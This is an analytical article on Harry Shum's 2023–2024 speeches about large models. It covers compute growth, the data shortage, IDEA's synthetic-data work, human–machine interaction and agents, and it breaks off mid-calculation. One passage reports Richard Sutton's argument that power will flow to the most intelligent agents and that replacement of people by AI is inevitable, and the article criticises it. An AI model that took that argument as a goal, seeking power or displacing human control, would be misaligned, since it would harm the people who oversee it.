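# Harry Shum's Chinese-language speeches on large models and AI governance, 2023–2024

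## Who Harry Shum is and which speeches are on record

Harry Shum (沈向洋, Shen Xiangyang) is a computer scientist who oversaw research and artificial intelligence at Microsoft and later founded the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA, 粤港澳大湾区数字经济研究院), a research institute in Shenzhen. He has chaired the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) since March 2023. In 2023 and 2024, as Chinese companies hurried to respond to ChatGPT, he spoke to Chinese audiences about what drives large AI models, what they are for and how to govern them.

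His own research is in computer vision and computer graphics. HKUST's *Prof. Harry Heung-Yeung SHUM* lists more than 250 papers and more than 50 US patents. He earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, according to his speaker biography at Integral Conversation, and the engineering academies of the United States and the United Kingdom elected him in 2017 and 2018. He spent most of his career at Microsoft. According to HKU's *Harry Shum*, a profile from the University of Hong Kong, he joined Microsoft Research in 1996 and moved to Beijing two years later as a founding member of the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia. He spent nine years there, rising from researcher to managing director, then moved to engineering on the Bing search engine. From 2013 to 2019 he was an executive vice president in charge of both Microsoft Research and the AI product division, according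 to SCUT's *SHEN Xiangyang*, a profile from South China University of Technology. He also contributed to the company's work on responsible AI, which means building requirements such as fairness, safety and accountability into products.

Sources disagree about Shum's title at IDEA, but "founding chairman" is the safer choice. The Hong Kong Government (2023) calls him its "Founding Chairman" in a press release. The University of Hong Kong and Integral Conversation use the same title, and South China University of Technology uses "Founder and Chairman". On the English website for its 2022 conference, IDEA (2022) calls him "president of the Founding Institute of IDEA". This looks like a machine translation of 创院理事长, founding chairman of the governing council, since 理事长 can be translated as either "president" or "chairman". The institute also has a separate post of 院长, the president who runs it.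 IDEA's *会议手册* (2025), the handbook for its 2025 conference, lists Guo Jian (郭健) as acting president.

The dates of Shum's university post are more certain. HKUST, a public university, announced a three-year term for him as council chairman from 6 March 2023, and has since announced a second from 6 March 2026. According to the Hong Kong government's release, he also sat on two of its advisory committees, one on attracting strategic enterprises, including technology companies, and one on the digital economy. These roles, and his leadership of an institute that develops AI products with business partners, give him inside knowledge of the subject and a stake in how his listeners see it.

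"Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a big AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. It covers language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and also models that handle images, sound or video. Many Chinese organizations responded quickly. At the Summer Davos forum in Tianjin in June 2023, Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, said that nearly a hundred new generative-AI companies had appeared in about six months. Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤* (2023) also reports that he compared large models to an operating system, the Windows or Android of a new era. A week later, the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin's *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023) reported that Chinese companies, universities and institutes had already released dozens of large models. The article uses the phrase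 that came to describe the period, the "war of a hundred models" (百模大战), and its page carries the banner "China must make its own large models". By then, Shum's audiences had mostly accepted that large models mattered, and they wanted to know who could afford to build one and what to do with it afterwards.

### The dated record

Four of Shum's appearances in 2023 and 2024 are documented to some extent. No full transcript of any of them has surfaced, and the available sources vary considerably in quality. The best is 环球网 (Huanqiu)'s *沈向洋外滩大会分享* (2024), a Chinese news report on his September 2024 speech at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund (外滩大会), an annual technology event in Shanghai. It gives the speech's full title and several direct quotations. AntTech's *Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Models* and Adminso's *Eight Thoughts on the Age of Large Models* (2024) summarize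 the same speech in English. Yicai's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation in the Age of AI* is a short introductory note on his 2023 appearance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every year.

| Date | Venue | Title | Main subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | WAIC opening ceremony, Shanghai | AI时代的科技合作 (Scientific and technological cooperation in the age of AI), a dialogue | International cooperation and the training of talent | A note in Chinese and English from Yicai; none of the exchange itself |
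| 2023, day unknown | IDEA conference, Shenzhen | Keynote, title unknown | IDEA's launches, including the rice-counting demonstration and a security chip | A brief retrospective summary from IDEA; no keynote text |
| 5 September 2024 | Bund conference, Shanghai | 大模型时代的机遇和挑战：技术融合，产业跃迁 (Opportunities and challenges in the age of large models: technology integration, industrial leap) | Human–machine interaction, agents, governance | A Chinese report with quotations from 环球网; English summaries from AntTech and Adminso |
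| November 2024 | IDEA conference, Shenzhen | Keynote, title unknown | The state of the field, joined to IDEA's launches | Reports of the speech; a list of launches from IDEA |

Yicai's note lists a "fireside" dialogue at WAIC between Shum and Saifur Rahman, president of the IEEE, an engineers' association with more than 400,000 members. The date comes from 环球网's report on the opening, *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), which names eight speakers and conversation partners, including Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, but not Shum. The evidence for the dialogue therefore rests on Yicai's note alone, which reads like a programme entry. It is still easy to believe, because Shum regularly took part in such dialogues at the conference. He talked with Henry Kissinger and Joshua Cooper Ramo at the 2021 opening and with the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau in 2022, and China Daily's *In the AI age,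 what will shape the future* (2025) reports that he was on stage again in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

No WAIC appearance by Shum in 2024 can be documented, though given the pattern of other years, he may have appeared. The gap probably matters little, because in these dialogues Shum brings along an old friend and draws him out. Even from a complete recording, we would learn more about Kissinger or Rahman than about Shum's own opinions. It is also unclear whether the exchange with Rahman was in Chinese.

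### What an IDEA keynote is

The IDEA conference (IDEA大会) is the institute's annual event, which Shum started in 2021 and which centres on his keynote. According to the 2022 conference website, he would present the year's trends in research and industry together with IDEA's own work, and eight of the institute's research centres would release results. The format is more explicit in the 2025 handbook, which describes the whole conference as a launch event (发布会) and schedules Shum from 9:20 to noon, in a session billed as his keynote "×" IDEA's innovation launch. Both sources combine Shum's keynote with IDEA's own announcements, so the keynotes of 2023 and 2024 probably followed the same format.

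The handbook singles out one IDEA launch from 2023, a demonstration called "counting rice" (数大米). It says IDEA used rice to prove the disruptive potential of computer vision as language models swept the world. Rice suits that purpose because the grains are small, nearly identical and overlapping, so a system has to find and separate each one to count them. Nearly everyone else was showing chatbots that year, and IDEA, founded by a vision researcher, wanted to show that computer vision could have its own breakthrough. The demonstration is weak evidence of that. The handbook gives no grain count, error rate or comparison with another system, and one staged success on one kind of object shows little about how well a model would handle other kinds.

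The other 2023 launch was a new version of the SPU, a co-processor for confidential computing (processing data while hiding it from the machine's operator). A company formed around the technology in Shenzhen the same year and raised tens of millions of yuan. The 2024 launches were DataMaker, a product for synthetic data (training data that a model or program generates, rather than data from people or the world), and the first open release of OpenSILAS, a system for managing drones and other low-flying aircraft. IDEA also announced work with Meituan, BYD and Tencent on embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot).

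This affects how far the keynotes can be relied on. When Shum surveys the field at his own conference, he leads up to something his institute has made. For example, in September 2024, according to Adminso, he told the Bund audience that the internet was close to running out of fresh training data. Two months later IDEA presented DataMaker, and its handbook refers to the next "ten-billion-dollar question" for large-model start-ups. The shortage may be real, and someone who believes in it would naturally build a product to meet it. But the keynote is not independent support for the claim, because the launch depends on the claim being true. It is good evidence of what Shum considers important, since his institute has put money and staff behind it.

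None of the accounts of the Bund speech mentions an IDEA product, and Shum appears in them as chairman of the HKUST council. Where he raises the same idea at both events, the Bund version is therefore better evidence of what he thinks.

### The Bund speech and the "eight thoughts"

The three accounts of this speech are not independent. Huanqiu's Chinese report and AntTech's summary make the same points in the same order and often in the same words, including the warning that no magical model will suddenly replace every workflow. The most likely explanation is a common press text. AntTech is a channel of Ant Group, the payments company that helps to organise the conference. Huanqiu labels its article a compiled report (综合报道) and prints one long sentence twice in a row, a mistake typical of pasted text. The similarities therefore indicate what the organisers wanted to publicise, but do little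 to confirm that Shum used those words.

Adminso's page is a different kind of text, fuller and much less reliable. It is a machine-translated repost of unstated origin, dated the afternoon of the speech, and it moves Shum to a "Bund Finance Summit". It is also the source that ties the list of "eight thoughts" (八个思考) to this speech. In slightly tidied English the headings are:

1. Computing power is the threshold
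2. Reflections on data
3. The next chapter of large models: embodied intelligence
4. Large models sweep across industries
5. AI agents: from vision to reality
6. Giving priority to AI governance
7. Rethinking the relationship between humans and machines
8. The essence of intelligence, and the century-long battle between neural networks and symbolic systems

The attribution holds up despite the wrong event name. Adminso's heading five matches a phrase in the Chinese report, where Shum speaks of agents going "from vision to landing" (从愿景到落地). Both sources cover governance and the human–machine relationship, and both mention John Markoff's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The Chinese report also touches on the use of large models in industry. It has no counterpart to headings one, two, three and eight, so Adminso is the only source for those, including everything Shum reportedly said at the Bund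 about compute and data.

Shum sounds more doubtful under two of these uncorroborated headings than he does in the press text. Under the third, he says that OpenAI's video generator Sora does not get physics reliably right, so it cannot serve as a complete model of the world, and he expects progress to come through robots and self-driving cars. Under the eighth, he admits that nobody can yet explain mathematically why abilities emerge in a model like GPT-3, and mentions that he had brought computer scientists to HKUST the year before to work on the question. This admission doesn't promote a product or flatter anyone, which is some reason to think it is his. The "battle" in the eighth heading is the rivalry between neural networks, which learn from examples, and symbolic systems, which follow rules that people write. It goes back to the 1950s, so "century-long" may be a mistranslation of 世纪之争,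 "contest of the century".

The English versions also sometimes change Shum's meaning. His opening question in the Chinese is how much of the shock of large models comes from human–computer interaction and how much from progress in machine intelligence. Adminso's English turns this into a choice between the two. AntTech's summary departs from the Chinese more subtly, saying that Shum calls the original purpose of AI development "IA", intelligence augmentation, which aims to extend human abilities instead of replacing people. In the Chinese quotation, he says only that "we" should keep that purpose clearly in mind, right after saying that technology exists to help people use machines better. IA is a reasonable inference from this, but he does not state it explicitly. The Chinese wording should take precedence where the versions differ.

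A list of "ten thoughts" (十个思考) on large models is also attributed to Shum. Searches found no page that contains it, so its headings and the speech it came from remain unknown. It could be a longer version of the eight or come from a different talk. The titles of his talks are similar enough to be confused. For example, Zhang (2025) reports a keynote called "Innovation and Reflections in the Era of Large Models", which Shum gave a few months after the period covered here.

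## Compute, data and algorithms: what Shum says drives large models

Shum built his November 2024 keynote at the IDEA conference around compute, algorithms and data, which he called the "three-piece set" (三件套) of artificial intelligence. Compute (算力) is the amount of calculation available or used to train and run a model. He argued that models keep getting larger, and that larger models need more data and far more compute to train. The internet has little good data left, he said, so developers will have to make their own. He expected the next breakthroughs in algorithms to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

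The fullest Chinese account is China Electronics News (2024), *合成数据成未来大模型训练关键*, a trade newspaper report that quotes Shum at some length but contains errors. For example, it explains "token" as 吞吐量, which means throughput. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and developers measure training data in tokens. The article's numbers therefore need checking, and some are wrong.

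### Fourfold a year

Shum cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the compute needed for the newest large models grows more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, it would grow by a factor of 4^10, or about 1.05 million, in ten years. According to Adminso's summary of the Bund speech two months earlier, Shum said compute had grown six- to sevenfold a year since 2010, slowing to about fourfold.

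Chips improve much more slowly. Moore's Law, named after Intel's Gordon Moore, holds that the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months at the same price. Huang's Law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes faster improvement in GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI training. China Electronics News defines it as AI performance doubling every year. Some other reports of the keynote attach the fourfold rate to Huang's Law, confusing how fast chips improve with how fast developers' use of compute grows.

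| Rate | What grows | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 24 months (Moore's Law, slow version) | Components on a chip | 32-fold |
| Doubling every 18 months (Moore's Law, fast version) | Components on a chip | About 100-fold |
| Doubling every year (Huang's Law) | AI performance of a GPU | About 1,000-fold |
| Fourfold every year (Shum, citing Epoch AI) | Compute used to train leading models | About 1.05 million-fold |

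The confusion matters because developers have to pay for whatever growth in compute doesn't come from better chips. If training compute grows a million-fold while each chip gets a thousand times better, the other factor of a thousand has to come from using more chips or running them for longer. A developer who wants to stay at the frontier must double its chip-hours every year, even if Huang's Law holds. This largely explains the rise of Nvidia, which Shum discussed at length. He said its market value had grown 300-fold in ten years, and that it had gone from being a supplier of hardware (乙方) to being the party that sets the terms (甲方).

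Huang separately predicted at Stanford in March 2024 that computing power would increase a million times in ten years, as Bu (2024) reported in *老黄:未来 10 年算力提高 100 万倍,对手芯片免费也比不过英伟达!*. The number happens to match 4^10, which may have added to the confusion. But it is a chip seller's forecast of what the industry will supply. Doubling every year would produce only a thousandth of that increase.

### When the square law holds

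Shum also said that demand for compute grows as the "square" (平方级) as models get larger. The standard approximation for training compute shows when this is true:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct it takes about four more. Training a model the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022), with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

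Doubling the parameters alone only doubles C. Doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples it, so the square law holds only if developers increase the data in proportion to the parameters. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio C is about 120N². Shum said that the amount of data has to grow too, but the newspaper's summary line omits this condition, so the square law seems to follow from parameters alone.

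Compute grows fourfold a year if parameters and data both double every year. At that pace, 20 trillion tokens would become 200 trillion in a little over three years and about 20,000 trillion in ten. If nobody can find that much text, data stops growing and compute rises only in proportion to the parameters. So Shum's square law can continue only if someone solves the data problem.

### How much text is left

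According to China Electronics News, Shum said that GPT-3 used 2 trillion tokens and GPT-4 about 20 trillion, and that GPT-5 would probably need about 200 trillion. He said 20 trillion was nearly all the cleaned internet data that anyone could find. The GPT-3 figure is too high; OpenAI's paper on the model reported training on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but 20 trillion is a reasonable order of magnitude, since *Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma et al., 2025) cites 15 trillion for the best open models of 2024.

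Adminso gives 2, 12 and 200 terabytes for the same three models, which measures storage, not tokens. The Chinese article may also confuse the two. It illustrates a trillion as 5 million books or 200,000 high-definition photographs. That works out to a normal 5 megabytes per photograph if the unit is bytes, but 5 million tokens per photograph, far too many, if it is tokens. Perhaps Shum's slides said only "T", and each reporter guessed the unit.

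The article also puts all the books in human history at only 2.1 billion tokens (21亿). At its own rate of 200,000 tokens per book, that would be about 10,000 books, fewer than many town libraries hold. The character 万 is probably missing. With it, the figure would be 21 trillion (21万亿), or about 105 million books, a plausible total for everything ever published. This correction slightly weakens Shum's case. If the world's books contain as much text as GPT-4's whole training set, good human writing has not run out, though developers can't easily get text that nobody has digitised or licensed.

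His comparison with people is sounder. Shum said that a university graduate has learned the equivalent of about 1,000 books, or 180 million tokens. Jiang and colleagues cite a similar estimate of less than 100 million tokens for a 13-year-old. By Shum's figures, GPT-4 was trained on about 100,000 times as much text as a graduate has learned. The data shortage therefore results partly from how inefficiently models learn, and a better way of learning would relieve it just as more data would.

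Other researchers share the worry. *SynthLLM*, from the Microsoft Research laboratory in Asia that Shum helped to found, describes a "data wall" as usable internet data becomes scarcer and more expensive, although it too promotes a synthetic-data method. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, told the 2025 Bund conference that AI was starting to reach the limits of human data, according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). His remedy was different, though; Li Wenyao (李文瑶, 2025) reports in *2025外滩大会* that he said AI should find new knowledge by interacting directly with the world, as people and other animals do.

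### How IDEA makes data

Shum warned against making data blindly. He said developers should collect real data, build a "context graph" (语境图谱) from it, use the graph to synthesise new data, and continue training the model on the result. Jiang and colleagues, half of whom work at IDEA, published a method in May 2025 that fits this description closely, though they do not mention IDEA's product, DataMaker.

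Their method starts with a collection of documents. A language model lists the important entities in each paragraph, such as companies or concepts. Each entity becomes a point in the graph, and a line joins any two that occur in the same paragraph. A program starts from one entity and one of its paragraphs, moves to neighbouring entities, and keeps the paragraphs closest in meaning to the starting paragraph. This produces a chain of related paragraphs, often from different documents. The program tends to choose entities it has used least, so that common topics don't crowd out rare ones. A language model then turns each chain into new training text: a story that links the paragraphs, a question that requires all of them, and a worked answer. For rare entities with few links, it writes a comparison of two of them instead.

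Jiang and colleagues give an example from finance. One document reports that a company is doing well and that the money its customers owe it has grown by 35%. Another warns that companies where this amount grows by more than 30% are at particular risk of bad debts. Text that combines the two can teach a model to be cautious about the company, which neither document would do alone.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using news articles too recent to be in its training data. On questions that required evidence from several articles, its score rose from 55.3% to 74.1% after training on synthetic text 4.5 times the size of the original collection. Training on the original articles alone made the model worse. A copy without this training scored 73.5% when it could look up the articles, so the main advantage of the training is that the model no longer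 has to search. On questions about single long texts, which have few links between them, the method did slightly worse than EntiGraph, an earlier technique that connects entities within one document (Yang and colleagues, *Synthetic continued pretraining*, 2024).

These gains are real, but they address a different shortage from the one in Shum's speech. The method helps a model learn more from a small specialised collection, such as a company's files. It also relies on a stronger model, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also covers EntiGraph, explains that it uses GPT-4 as the generator because the question is data efficiency, "not self-sufficiency". A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that synthetic text could fill the 180-trillion-token shortfall in Shum's forecast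 for GPT-5.

Shum claimed that DataMaker raised reasoning accuracy by more than 25.4% and cut costs by 85.7% on average. The second figure apparently refers to token cost, the price of having a model read or write text, which would fall to a seventh. Both figures are IDEA's own, and China Electronics News gives no task, model or baseline for either. The accuracy gain is at least credible if it is relative, because in the paper a smaller amount of synthetic text raised the score from 55.3% to 70.9%, an improvement of 28%. Jiang and colleagues also expect considerable long-term savings in computation, because a model trained this way can work from shorter inputs and no longer has to look up documents, but they give no figure.

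Shum also announced a way to train on encrypted synthetic data, so that organisations could share private information safely. He said it improved specialised reasoning by 12.8% to 24.1%. This may be the more promising idea, since private records contain a lot of human data that never reached the internet. Outsiders can now test some of the related work. *DataArc-SynData-Toolkit*, by Shi, Yang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jiang's, presents an open-source toolkit for making synthetic data. They say that convoluted workflows had severely limited the use of earlier tools.

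### Ten thousand cards

Chinese developers call GPUs "cards" (卡) because they come mounted on circuit boards. According to Adminso, Shum joked at the Bund conference that a company without 10,000 cards can hardly count as a large-model company. Nvidia's A100, which American export rules have kept out of China since 2022, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in this kind of work, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the formula for training compute implies that 10,000 A100s would train the 70-billion-parameter model in about five and a half days. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data, would take the same cluster about 18 months. A company with 10,000 cards could therefore easily train a good medium-sized model but would barely have enough to compete at the frontier.

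Shum did not think that everyone had to compete at the largest scale. He said that a general-purpose model takes tens of thousands of cards, a model for one industry takes thousands, and a model for one enterprise takes hundreds. Of the large models registered in China, 70% were industry models, and he expected the share to grow. He was describing a country where a few companies train general models and most build narrower ones, a pattern that a chip shortage would also produce.

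In November 2023, Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, had complained that Chinese companies were wasting resources by building one foundation model (a general model on which others build) after another when the country needed applications. Baidu already had a foundation model, so it would have benefited from fewer rivals. Shum reached a similar conclusion from the cost of GPUs, but he was less blunt and didn't tell anyone to stop building models.

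Xu Zhijun (徐直军), then rotating chairman of the equipment maker Huawei, addressed the compute shortage at the company's annual conference in September 2024. He said that the American restrictions would last and that Chinese chip manufacturing would lag for a long time. He argued that China should therefore rely on chips it could make and compensate by linking many of them into one large system, a product that Huawei sells. His approach accepted slower progress in each chip and higher electricity use. A few months later, Li Guojie (2025), in *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*, still listed the way out of the compute shortage among the questions of general concern, along with whether scaling had reached a ceiling.

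### The forecasts two years on

Shum's best forecast was that the algorithms behind OpenAI's o1 would lead to "stunning" breakthroughs within a few years. Since 2017, he said, the field had mostly added data and compute to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind the GPT models. Such a model learns to predict the next token, which he described as a clever way of compressing all the data, and it answers immediately. o1, released two months before the keynote, also learned by reinforcement and worked through a problem before answering. AlphaGo had used reinforcement learning to beat the world's best Go players, but it could only play Go, while o1 could handle programming, physics and chemistry.

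OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a general speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models. It adds that developers began to spend more compute on answering at about the same time, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole speed-up. One of its four measures showed no speed-up. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

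This success complicates what Shum said about data. The formula C ≈ 6ND covers only training on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a program or another model scores them, so compute can keep growing after the human text runs out. These attempts have little to do with context graphs, but they are synthetic data in a broad sense, which fits Shum's remark that o1 needed strongly logical data, much of it not available online.

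Pretraining has not stalled either. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He described pretraining as training a compressor, much as Shum had. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the data for METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, so progress on ordinary prose may have been different.

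The slow years include the release of GPT-5, which Shum had predicted would use ten times GPT-4's data. OpenAI has not said how much it used. But gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into practice at once. If that is right, part of the recent acceleration is catching up. Even so, the steepest improvement came more than a year after Shum said that the internet's good text was nearly used up. The shortage has not stopped progress, though the loss figures alone can't show how much of that progress came from synthetic data.

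Spending on compute has at least been consistent with Shum's forecast. Li Wenyao reports that the computer scientist Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) told the 2025 Bund conference that scaling still worked and that reasoning models had added a second curve. Zhang put the main American technology companies' AI-related investment for that year at more than $300 billion. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong discussion, expected training compute to stay on trend until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses for a single AI company would be ready.

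Ten more years of growth at that rate is much less plausible. If chips double in performance every year without using more power, and training runs stay the same length, fourfold annual growth would still require about 1,000 times as many chips after ten years. One company would then need about 1,000 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. The million-fold figure is a good illustration of how fast compute has been growing but a poor forecast.

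Meanwhile, matching an existing level of ability has become very cheap. The cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Roodman's report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a doctoral-level science exam for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They also say that the price of AI is falling six times faster than the price of compute. If they are comparing rates of growth, the price of compute falls only about 1.5-fold a year, which is closer to Moore's Law than to Huang's, and most of the saving must come from better models and software.

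These are the costs of using a model, whereas Shum's 10,000 cards are for training one. Most businesses in his audience were never going to train a general model, so the cost of use mattered more to them, and the chip shortage is a much smaller obstacle than it is for the few Chinese companies training frontier models.

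## Human–machine interaction, augmentation and agents

In his Bund speech, Shum asked how much of the shock of large models came from human–computer interaction and how much from progress in machine intelligence. The answer matters to businesses that will never train a general model. They can do well by designing good products around someone else's model if the shock came mostly from interaction, but if it came mostly from intelligence, the advantage lies with whoever has the best model.

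According to Adminso, Shum said that the main progress of the past few decades had been in how people and computers interact, and that AI would remain a tool for a long time. He also thought that ChatGPT and Microsoft, his former employer, could together become the greatest company of the AI era.

### From windows to conversation

Huanqiu gives Shum's sequence of human–computer interaction as graphical interfaces, search, recommendation and conversation. He still used it two years later, according to 网易's *沈向洋刚讲了好多AI非共识啊* (2026), a report on his keynote at the 2026 IDEA conference. The report calls human–computer interaction a long-running theme in his thinking. In this version, the first three steps belong to the PC, the internet and the mobile internet, and each produced its own technologies, products and business models.

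With each new kind of interface, people have done less to translate what they want into something a machine can carry out. Before graphical interfaces, users had to remember commands and type them exactly. Windows put the commands on the screen. A search engine accepts a few words and finds pages that nobody has listed in a menu. A recommendation feed needs no request, because it predicts what a person wants from what they watched or bought before. A conversational model accepts an ordinary sentence, and the user can correct the result with another.

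The machine has to do that work instead, so interaction and intelligence are harder to separate than Shum's question implies. A windowed desktop needs hardly any machine learning, search and recommendation need a lot, and open-ended conversation was impossible until language models became good enough.

The best evidence for his view is ChatGPT. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, but most of the public hadn't noticed it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model had less knowledge but was better at following instructions. ChatGPT combined this kind of training with a chat window and shocked the public within weeks, although developers already had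 access to models of similar ability.

In November 2026, Shum said that the past year's advances in mathematics, programming and video generation had made a huge impact, according to 智东西's *欢迎黄仁勋归来！沈向洋近3小时硬核演讲* (2026). A better interface accounts for little of that. A mathematician can type a problem into much the same box as in 2022, but the model can now solve it.

He was struck even more by an observation from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that about a billion people have used a large model and about 20 million have used one in fields such as mathematics and programming, but only about 5,000 are at the frontier. The two reports define this last group differently. 网易 describes them as the people who really understand how powerful the most advanced AI is, and 智东西 as the people who have a chance to use it. The difference matters because better products could spread understanding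 but could not give people access to a model that its developer has not released. Shum said that he might not be among the 5,000 either.

### Augmentation and automation

At the Bund, Shum recommended *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015) by John Markoff, a longtime technology reporter at the New York Times. Markoff traces two traditions to two laboratories near each other in 1960s California. At Stanford University, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to build machines that could do what human minds do. At the Stanford Research Institute, Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to make people better at solving problems, and his group invented the mouse and built early systems for linking and sharing documents. Windows descends largely from Engelbart's tradition, which helps explain why Shum cited Markoff for the claim that the real winners in computing were those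 who worked on interaction.

Engelbart aimed for intelligence augmentation, or IA. Automation, by contrast, gives a task to a machine so that nobody has to do it. Translation software augments a translator when it suggests phrases, and automates the task when it publishes the translation by itself.

Markoff presents AI and IA as a choice designers make, though he recognises that technology that extends people's abilities can also displace them. According to Huanqiu, Shum spoke of the two advancing together (融合共进). This position is more comfortable, but it leaves open what a company should do when the two conflict.

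A coding assistant can augment programmers' work and still eliminate some of their jobs. Suppose a company has ten programmers and the assistant raises each one's output by 50%. The programmers still decide what to build and check the result, so for each of them this is augmentation. But if the company needs no more software than before, it now needs only 10 ÷ 1.5, or about seven, programmers, so three people lose their jobs even though the assistant can't do all of anyone's job.

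Cheaper software may also lead customers to buy more of it. If labour is the only cost and the company passes on the whole saving, the number of programmers it needs is

n = 10 × a^(ε − 1)

Here a is the factor by which output per programmer rises, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a = 1.5, the company needs about eight programmers if ε is 0.5, ten if it is 1 and fifteen if it is 2. The same assistant can therefore shrink or enlarge the team, depending on the market for software. Shum asked developers to keep the original purpose of AI in mind. Doing so can influence how they design a tool, but it doesn't determine how many people their customers employ.

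The distinction gets harder to maintain as the tools improve. 量子位's *WAIC信息爆炸！大佬们都在说什么，笔记看这里* (2026) reports that Yin Qi (印奇), chairman of the Chinese model developer StepFun, told the conference in July 2026 that coding agents could complete several days of development on their own. He also called AI a productivity tool, not a replacement for human labour, and expected it to create new occupations. But companies used to pay programmers for those days of work, so the agents have replaced people at that task. Yin could still be right about employment as a whole, but that is a forecast that depends on new jobs appearing quickly enough.

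A more useful test is whether the result is better when a person stays involved. In the mid-2000s, a good chess player working with a program could beat the program alone. Today's programs are so strong that the person adds very little. If this happens in a job, an employer may still want a person to take responsibility or reassure customers, but no longer needs one to improve the work.

Richard Sutton took this reasoning much further in his speech at the 2025 Bund conference. According to Xinmin (2025), he argued that people will understand and build intelligence, that superintelligent AI or humans augmented by it will soon far surpass today's human intelligence, and that power and resources will flow to the most intelligent agents. He concluded that replacement by AI is inevitable. His claim about power is weak, because property, law and political office also determine who controls resources,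 and the cleverest people are rarely the most powerful. Still, his argument raises a real problem for Shum, since augmentation is a stable goal only while people have something to add or institutions keep them in charge for other reasons.

### Agents by adjustment

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. Adminso reports that Shum called agents the real "super-applications" of the AI era and said that ChatGPT was still a long way from being one. A true agent would have to combine workflow, industry knowledge, an application framework, a platform, skills and dialogue, most of which have to do with the system around the model.

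According to Huanqiu, Shum expected the age of agents to come through a long process of 磨合 between technology, engineering and markets, rather than through one magical, powerful model that suddenly replaced every workflow. The word 磨合 refers to running in a new machine until its parts fit together. He said developers should start from a real need, understand what the model can do, and build a workflow in which AI is deeply involved.

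*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is a good test of the technological part of this forecast. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture and video production. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the judges find the agent's work at least as good. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, so they are much closer to real jobs than exam questions are.

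The best agent at launch scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Its results table also lists about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is much faster than the slow adjustment Shum described. Better models also seem to matter more than he suggested, since one Anthropic model scored about twice as high as another. But he was right that no model would suddenly replace everything, as even the best one still fails on most of the projects.

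The index measures what agents can do, not how many clients use them or what those clients pay. It also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team, where much of Shum's adjustment would take place.

A simple calculation shows how adoption could lag behind ability and then catch up quickly. Suppose a project takes a professional 11.5 hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the professional starts again from nothing if the attempt fails. If p is the agent's success rate, the expected human time is

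1 + 11.5 × (1 − p) hours

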